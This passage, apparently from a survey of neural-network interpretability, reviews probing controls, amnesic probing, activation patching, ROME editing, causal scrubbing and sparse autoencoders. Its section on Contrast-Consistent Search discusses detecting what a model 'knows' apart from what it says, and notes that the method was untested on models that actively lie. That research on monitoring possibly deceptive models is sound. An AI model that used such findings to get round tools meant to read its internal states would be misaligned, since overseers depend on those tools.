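Comparison with a random network does not show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. If the activations preserve everything about a sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability by training probes on meaningless tasks.

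Their main task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "film" might always be number 12 and "good" always number 3. Nothing about grammar helps with these labels, and a probe can only memorize them word by word. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

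and tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one at labeling parts of speech, but it was much better at memorizing meaningless labels. Probes of that size were common at the time. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units reduced memorization with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, the usual remedy, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably reduce it. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the representations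 it is given.

Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. Linear probes scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, which had suggested that the first represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe there may be identifying each word and memorizing its usual label.

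Hewitt and Liang also applied the linear probe to an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and the probe's selectivity was still 20.6. Selectivity therefore can't show that a particular layer gained the property through training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes further than this evidence allows when it takes high selectivity to mean that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

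Low selectivity is also ambiguous. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task, since activations that identify a word contain enough information to look up any label attached to it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) objects to judging a probe by one number, because a researcher can always gain accuracy by making the probe more complex, or make it simpler by accepting lower accuracy. It recommends weighing accuracy against complexity explicitly.

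Researchers still use control probes, adapted to the question being studied. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Early positions worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so position is unlikely to explain the whole result.

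### Random categories for real words

*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) applied random controls to a method closely related to probing. Psychologists have asked people to list the features of common things, such as that a raven is a bird. Other researchers had trained models to predict these features from word embeddings, and took success as evidence that the embeddings contain the corresponding knowledge. On one standard collection of 541 nouns and 2,526 features, predictions from BERT's embeddings had an F1 score of 0.25, compared with 0.01 when random numbers replaced the feature values.

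In the 2026 study that also shuffled activations under attention maps, Abdelhalim and colleagues replaced each noun's true category with a random one and left its other features unchanged. A raven, for example, might be labeled as furniture. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, and they concluded that the method is insensitive to meaning. But a noun in this collection has 13.4 features on average, and most of what the model had to predict was still true, so the score had limited room to fall.

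Shuffling all the features was a harsher test, and the score fell to 0.10. The paper describes the scores for shuffled features as "nearly the same" as the originals, but that description doesn't fit well with a drop of more than half. The paper's argument is stronger when each score is compared with its ceiling, the best score the method could reach. Predicting the feature lists from themselves scored only 0.27 for the real lists and 0.13 for the shuffled ones. The real features thus reached 93% of their ceiling and the shuffled ones 77%. On a collection of numerical ratings, the corresponding shares were 82% and 51%. Embeddings predict real features better than shuffled ones, but a raw score gives little idea of how much better.

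### Properties the task did not need

Even if the controls come out well and the property really is in the activations, the network may have no use for it, like the cinema number in the toy classifier. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks that they could be fairly sure had no use for the property being probed.

The researchers trained a network on an inference task, using only pairs of sentences whose main verbs were both in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. Because tense never varied, it could not help the network choose between answers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then used probes to predict the tense of new sentences, some past and some present.

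For one BiLSTM, the probe was right 82.8% of the time on the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% of the time on the other network. Results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. The probe's training and test sentences shared no target words, so memorized words cannot explain the scores.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, as in the random encoders of 2018. When Ravichander and colleagues started training with random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for that design. This was still better than guessing, and whether tense had varied in training again made little difference.

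They also built an artificial task in which the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c*, which was irrelevant to the task, at random into half the strings. Probes could detect the *c* well above chance. The probes were less accurate on smaller networks, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

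These experiments show that probe accuracy does not depend on whether a property is useful for the task. They don't show that the network trained on ordinary pairs ignored tense, because nobody intervened on that network. Ravichander and colleagues still considered probes useful when someone plans to reuse a network's activations for another purpose, because then it matters what information is available, regardless of how it got there.

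### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into a tool for intervention. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, then erasing them from its activations should make its predictions worse. They trained a linear probe for the property, took the direction w that it relied on, and removed that direction from every activation:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

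If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), and a probe that uses only the direction w now gets zero for every sentence. Other directions may still carry the property, so they trained another probe on what was left and repeated the procedure until a probe did no better than guessing the most common label. When a property has many labels, each step removes many directions.

Removing that many directions could harm the predictions whatever information the directions contained. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for BERT's last layer, which has 768 activations per word. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, partly because the words were in its input.

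| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Kind of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Beginning of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could easily identify the beginnings of phrases from the activations, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's predictions. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing information at random, which is good evidence that the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage, although six properties are too few to say much about a correlation.

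The result for phrases applies only to the last layer with the words visible, so it does not show that BERT never uses phrases. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal. They also found that phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers.

The large effect in the first row of the table came from removing 738 of the 768 directions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random removal did more damage than the real erasure. BERT got 8.7% of words right after grammatical relations were erased and 4.7% after random removal. By the test's own rule, this is no evidence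 that BERT uses grammatical relations. Random removal also did more damage than erasing a finer division into parts of speech.

Removing only one direction per label restored support for the original conclusion. Each direction is the difference between the average activation for one label and the average for all the others. Removing the 41 directions for grammatical relations lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions lowered it to 94.0%. BERT therefore does seem to use grammatical relations, but erasing them lowers accuracy by about 15 points, not 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for phrases, so they did not retest the best-known case of readable but unused information.

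All these methods remove only what a linear probe can find, so a property can remain in another form after it is erased. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's early layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it.

### A search for knowledge without labels

Probes normally need correct labels, so they are hard to use for detecting false statements about matters that people cannot check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find what a model "knows", as distinct from what it writes, without any labels.

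They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". They recorded the activations for both and subtracted the average of each group, so that a probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe then assigned each statement a probability p of being true, and training minimized

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Answering 0.5 to everything would also satisfy it, so the second term penalizes indecision. A pair of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

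Burns and colleagues called their method Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS. They argued that truth obeys rules of consistency, and that few other things a language model represents were likely to obey them. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

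Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the test questions. The accuracy of one model's own answers then dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. The model seemed to retain knowledge when its output went wrong, but the unusual prompt may have caused the drop. According to a footnote in the paper, models behaved much the same after correctly answered examples. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested models that were actively lying.

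Another of their results was evidence against the theory. They took the differences between the two statements' activations and split them along the direction in which they varied most. This method, a form of principal component analysis (PCA), makes no use of the consistency of truth, yet it scored 70.1%.

### Other features satisfy the same loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that features other than truth can also minimize the loss. For any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes the first term [h − h]², which is zero. One of the two probabilities is always zero, so the second term is also zero. The table compares truth with an irrelevant feature, whether the question begins with "Are".

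| Question | Truth: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Begins with "Are": p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe and any chosen set of answers, some other probe gives those answers with the same loss. Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. Training might still find a probe that tracks truth if truth is the most prominent feature in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues needed experiments.

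The experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, CCS identified favourable reviews well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as random guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, now separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly.

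Real datasets don't contain such a feature, so the next experiment used the opinion of a character named Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her view of whether the review was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. CCS and the other unsupervised methods mostly learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't include her answer to the final question, but almost half the CCS probes still predicted that answer when the text was about a company. The other methods were less affected.

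Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the opinion experiments may have a simpler explanation, in which the probe registers only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was also clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Under either explanation, the probe did not find whether the review was favourable, and the loss did not indicate a problem.

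On a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, accuracy also changed with a less contrived prompt, which included an instruction to interpret questions literally. If the probe had found the model's knowledge, this instruction should not have affected its accuracy. CCS also agreed with PCA more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, which suggests that the consistency condition contributes little.

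The accuracy that Burns and colleagues measured on ordinary prompts is still valid, and pairs of opposite statements are still a useful way to collect activations. But a low loss does not show that a probe has found what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency conditions to have the same problem, because a capable model can represent what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs may be as consistent as the truth.

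Probes trained with labels do not have this ambiguity. They worked well throughout these experiments, and in later comparisons they often outperformed sparse autoencoders. But they need correct labels, which people cannot supply for questions beyond human knowledge.

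## Interventions, 2020 to 2026: when changing the network also misleads

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so from about 2020 researchers increasingly changed activations instead of only reading them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, sort the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. An intervention can show that the output depends on an activation, but researchers usually wanted to know more, such as where a network stores a fact or which parts together perform a task. An intervention can have the intended effect and still lead researchers to the wrong answer to those questions.

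### Patching one fact

Activation patching replaces information in a network with information from another run, rather than removing it as amnesic probing does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves one component's activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling the city. If it still answers "Rome", the component may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may supply the same information.

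Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a variant called causal tracing, which needs three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its value from the first run. The effect of that activation is

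P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

In one example of this kind, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. An activation that raised the probability back to 0.462 would account for half the loss.

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers, which process each position separately. Their contribution at that position peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

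They proposed from these results that MLP layers in the middle of the model recognize a subject and produce what the model has memorized about it, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of these MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Where editing works

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues rewrote facts in the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats one MLP layer's weight table W as a memory that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value v, which stands for what the model recalls. In its simplest form the edit is

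W′ = W + (v_new − W k) kᵀ / (k · k)

so that W′ k = v_new. If the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the key for the Colosseum is (0, 1), the edit changes only the first column of W, and the Colosseum stays in Rome. Real keys overlap, so ROME adds a correction to protect other memories. On a standard set of 10,000 questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Editing worked at the location that tracing had identified, which seemed to confirm the tracing result. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that such an experiment does not show whether editing elsewhere would have worked just as well. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, could recall, traced each one separately, and then edited it at nine different layers.

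Many facts traced to layers that people did not usually edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still rewrite them. Edits at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved more than 96%. If tracing showed where to edit, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that traced most strongly to that layer. Instead, they worked slightly worse for those facts, with a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

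When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relation when they used other editing methods, or when they scored the edits on paraphrases or on similar subjects that should have stayed the same. They then changed the task, for instance to erasing a fact or strengthening it, to look for a case where tracing would predict editing success. Tracing helped most on a task they designed to resemble it, in which they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

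So researchers cannot use tracing to choose which layer to edit, or take a successful edit as confirmation that the layer had stored the fact. The tracing measurements are still valid, as is the finding that MLP layers matter at the last piece of the subject's name. ROME also works better on average when it edits at that position than at others. Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing answer different questions. They suggested that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, which is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture.

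Some researchers continued to choose layers by tracing. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) traced relations such as "is located in" and edited the fifth MLP layer based on the result. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) traced facts in a two-layer toy model and chose the first layer. The edits may have worked well, but Hase and colleagues' results suggest that tracing was not the reason.

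### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Patching a whole component shows only that something in it matters. To find out what, researchers began to patch a single direction and leave everything else in the component alone. If v is a direction of length 1, a patch from run A into run B changes the activations h_B to

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Makelov and colleagues found that such a patch can have the intended effect even when the network doesn't use the direction. Their toy network receives a number x, computes three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third number. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

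The illusion appears when patching along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 in the plane of the first two numbers. An input of 1 gives the point (1, 0), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0). These points are 4/√2 apart along v, and moving the first point that far along v adds (2, 2). The patched point is (3, 2), which no input can produce. The second number is now 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

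| Patch from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1 | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First number | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second number | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First and second numbers, whole | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal of the first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Third number | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

The diagonal patch uses the variation in a number that the output ignores to switch on a number that otherwise never varies. Someone who saw only the last two rows would wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries x just as the third number does.

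They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, the sentence stops just before saying who John gave some milk to, and the model completes it with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this task to a circuit, a small set of connected parts of the model that perform it together. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the MLP layer in layer 8, which lies between the two groups of heads.

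Makelov and colleagues searched for the signal in that MLP layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 0% means no change and anything above 100% means the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

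| Place | Everything patched | Trained direction patched | Same direction, minus the part that later components ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The direction in the residual stream passes every comparison. The direction in the MLP layer has a sizeable effect, but most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence patterns, so DAS had not merely memorized its training examples. As a randomized baseline, they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones and could still find a direction in it, with an even stronger effect.

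This also suggests why ROME works in so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction. The effect almost disappeared when they removed the part of that direction that the rest of the model does not use. An edit can therefore create a new pathway in a layer that played no part in recalling the fact. Such an edit is still useful to an engineer who only wants to change the answer, but it is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

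They admitted that calling something an illusion requires some idea of the true explanation, and that nobody has a good definition of a true explanation. The MLP layer might contain two pathways for the signal that cancel each other out, in which case the patch separates them. They thought this unlikely, because their argument implies that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts would have to contain such a pair.

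### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They objected first to the test in the last column of the table above. In the toy network, the third number carries x, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. But the output depends on the hidden numbers only through 2 × second + third, and the part of (0, 0, 1) along this combination is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject a correct direction.

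The example is weaker than it looks, because the patching formula needs a direction of length 1 and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues wrote that rescaling would strengthen their case. But patching along the rescaled direction, (0, 0.89, 0.45), gives an output of 5, so the true direction passes the test. The misleading diagonal then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output rescales to the same direction. The test tells the two apart only if the third number belongs to a separate component from the first two, in which case the diagonal correctly loses its whole effect.

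In GPT-2 the components are separate, since the signal can bypass the MLP layer through the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had said that their argument relies on treating such components as meaningful units. They showed that a different choice of axes in the toy network makes the diagonal the true carrier of x. Wu and colleagues are also right that later layers need not use all the variation that inputs cause in activations. A faithful direction may therefore contain a part that the rest of the network ignores, and finding such a part does not discredit the direction.

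Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They had seen figures around 85% in their own work on another model, and regarded 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues preferred a percentage score that can be large even when a patch has very little effect. If a model favours one name by 50.5% to 49.5% and a patch changes this to 50.25% to 49.75%, the score is about 50%. But GPT-2's preferences in this task are much stronger. It favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a score of 46.7% means the patch reduced this to about 6 to 1. That is a real shift, although the model still favours the right name, and Makelov and colleagues argued that three such components together would change the answer.

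The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction is trained only to return one particular answer and will probably fail on any other fact, so it is weak evidence of how the model stores facts in general. This objection applies less to the comparison with ROME, which also rewrites one fact at a time.

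When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, they got almost the same numbers. Patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the expected answer in 70% of cases, and patching one in the MLP layer did so in 4%. Both groups therefore believe that the residual stream carries the signal and that this MLP layer hardly does. They disagree about whether a patch that works through an unused pathway reveals hidden structure or creates it. Either view supports using DAS to search in the residual stream, where everything at a position has to pass, and checking how later components use a direction before naming it.

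### Scrubbing away everything an explanation leaves out

An explanation of a circuit covers many parts at once, but a patch tests them one at a time. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, introduced a way to test the whole explanation. The method treated each explanation as a list of what matters and replaced everything else.

Suppose the explanation is that one unit checks whether the first of three numbers is above 3, another unit checks the second, and the network answers "true" if either check succeeds. The first unit should then give the same result for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3, so a researcher can copy its activation from one run to the other. The third number has no role in the explanation, so the researcher can take anything that depends only on that number from a random input. Causal scrubbing makes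 all such replacements at once, working backwards from the output. If the explanation is complete, the network should perform as well as before.

The Redwood team first applied this method to their own explanation of a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They had worked out which attention heads performed which checks. Testing the claim that three particular heads pass the important information to the output preserved 93% of the model's performance. Adding claims about how the heads obtain their information reduced this to 88% or 84%, depending on the heads, and testing the full explanation preserved 72%. The team concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways.

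They also tested a popular explanation of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "A B" and a later "A", the model predicts "B". In the usual account, one attention head marks each word with the word before it, and a second head finds a word marked "A" and copies it. In a model with two attention layers, the simple version of this account preserved only 35% of the performance. Adding more routes for the information to the account raised the figure to 86%. The simple account was partly right, but it left out most of what made the heads useful on this text.

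It is less clear how good 86% or 72% is. A few months later, a member of the team regretted having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers, and could no longer say whether the explanations were mostly right or too incomplete to be useful. One reader worried that the method sets the bar for a circuit too high, but it can also set the bar too low. Redwood Research warned that a false explanation may pass if it is vague enough to leave a correlation in place, and that some claims cannot fail because no other input in the data shares the relevant property.

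Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later called the negative results the work's core contribution and wrote that they had led the team to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. These conclusions go well beyond what results from two small models can show, but few researchers have tested their own explanation this hard and published the result.

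In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied statistical tests to six circuits from earlier papers. They tested whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains only necessary parts. Circuits built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. One discovered circuit, which completes documentation for computer code, passed the third test. In two of the circuits, Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the published connections with little effect. These tests are specific to circuits, while *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general statistical framework.

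### Several explanations that all pass

A model may have more than one circuit for a task, though researchers often speak of "the" circuit. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1 and the output is the larger of the two. Deleting either unit leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who deletes one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Yet either unit can produce the output alone, so each is a complete circuit by itself. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues, who found backup components in real language models that become active only when another component is missing.

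Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to calculate this from simpler steps:

| Inputs | First method: "at least one" and not "both" | Second method: "only the first" or "only the second" | XOR |
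|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 and not 0 | 0 or 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 and not 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 and not 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 and not 1 | 0 or 0 | 0 |

A network's inputs and outputs cannot show which method it uses. Méloux and colleagues tried both of the field's main strategies for finding the method by looking inside the network. In the first, researchers find a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour and then interpret the units in that part. Many different parts of the XOR network reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each part had many interpretations that fitted.

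The same activations can support two interpretations. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. If a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", the unit appears to detect whether at least one input is 1. With a threshold of 1.5, it appears to detect whether both are. The activations alone give no reason to choose one threshold over the other.

In the second strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its steps. They then patch those activations and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and each passed with perfect scores in several different places. This is a strong form of non-identifiability, because the explanations differ in their steps or location and no further test of the same kind could distinguish them.

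The results show that a perfect score on these criteria does not make an explanation unique. Because these networks are tiny, the results do not show how many rival explanations would fit a language model. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the lack of a unique explanation may not always matter. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that does so reliably, but finding out how the network actually works requires stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that have to agree.

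*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal theory of the second strategy as a foundation for this kind of research. An explanation consists of an algorithm and a map connecting the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and interventions on the network and the algorithm should have matching effects. An early worry, acknowledged in Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, was that researchers have to guess which algorithms to test and might miss the real structure.

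Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found the opposite danger in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The theory does not limit how complicated the map may be. They proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, sufficiently powerful maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. Flexible maps can therefore fit even a network with random weights, which has learned no algorithm. Roughly speaking, if every input produces different activations, a powerful map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's steps itself. Hewitt and Liang had found a similar problem with large probes, which could memorize meaningless labels.

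Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, such as the single directions that DAS finds. That rules out the extreme cases, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow without that assumption. A successful match is therefore evidence for an algorithm only to the extent that the network does store information linearly, which the match alone cannot establish.

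## Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend on the same assumption, that networks store information along directions in their activations. Unlike a probe or DAS, an SAE doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. They train it on a large sample of activations to get a dictionary of directions, often tens of thousands, and then work out what activates each one. The method dominated interpretability for about a year from the spring of 2024. Most systematic comparisons with random baselines and simpler tools came later.

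### More concepts than neurons

Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, as neuron 221 in BERT did. Elhage and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. According to their superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. Its activations x are then a sum

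x = Σ_j a_j f_j

where the f_j are the directions, which researchers call features, and the amounts a_j are zero for nearly all concepts on any one input.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but the network needs to represent three concepts: music at (1, 0), law at (−0.5, 0.87) and food at (−0.5, −0.87). A text about music, with strength 2, gives the activations (2, 0). Multiplying the activations by a concept's direction, number by number, then adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero, gives an estimate of that concept's strength. Here the estimates are correct: 2 for music and 0 for law and food. A text about both music and law, each with strength 1, gives the activations (0.5, 0.87), and the estimates for music and law are 0.5, half their true strength. If few texts are about both, the overlap does little harm and the layer needs one fewer neuron. However, neither neuron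 represents a single concept. The second, for example, is positive for law and negative for food.

Researchers use an SAE to undo the overlap. It has two layers:

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first layer computes the latents z, of which there are many more than neurons. The second rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction per latent, each multiplied by how active its latent is. Training minimizes the average of

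‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active latents, so a larger λ leaves fewer active. Some later designs limit activity more directly. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold.

The usual measure of the reconstruction is

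variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 100, and the SAE's average squared error is 29, the variance explained is 0.71.

A good reconstruction does not show that the latents match the network's own features. Suppose "red" is the direction (1, 0), "square" is (0, 1), and a red square gives (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each rebuilds this perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent for "red square", pointing along (0.71, 0.71), also rebuilds it perfectly, with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of only 1.41λ. If red squares are common, training will therefore favour the combined latent, even in a network that keeps colour and shape apart. The result also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained the same SAE several times from different random starting points, and only about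 30% of the features appeared in more than one run, according to Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

### Why the latents won people over

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and found latents that responded to recognizable things, such as DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. When they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, Claude kept bringing up the bridge regardless of the question.

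This was better evidence than most neuron labels had. Each latent seemed to have one meaning, there was a theory of why neurons did not, and the bridge demonstration showed that at least one label described an effect on the output as well as a pattern in the input. But this evidence did not show that the dictionary was complete, or that SAEs were a good way to steer a model. Asking Claude to talk about the bridge might have worked just as well, and Anthropic had not compared the two.

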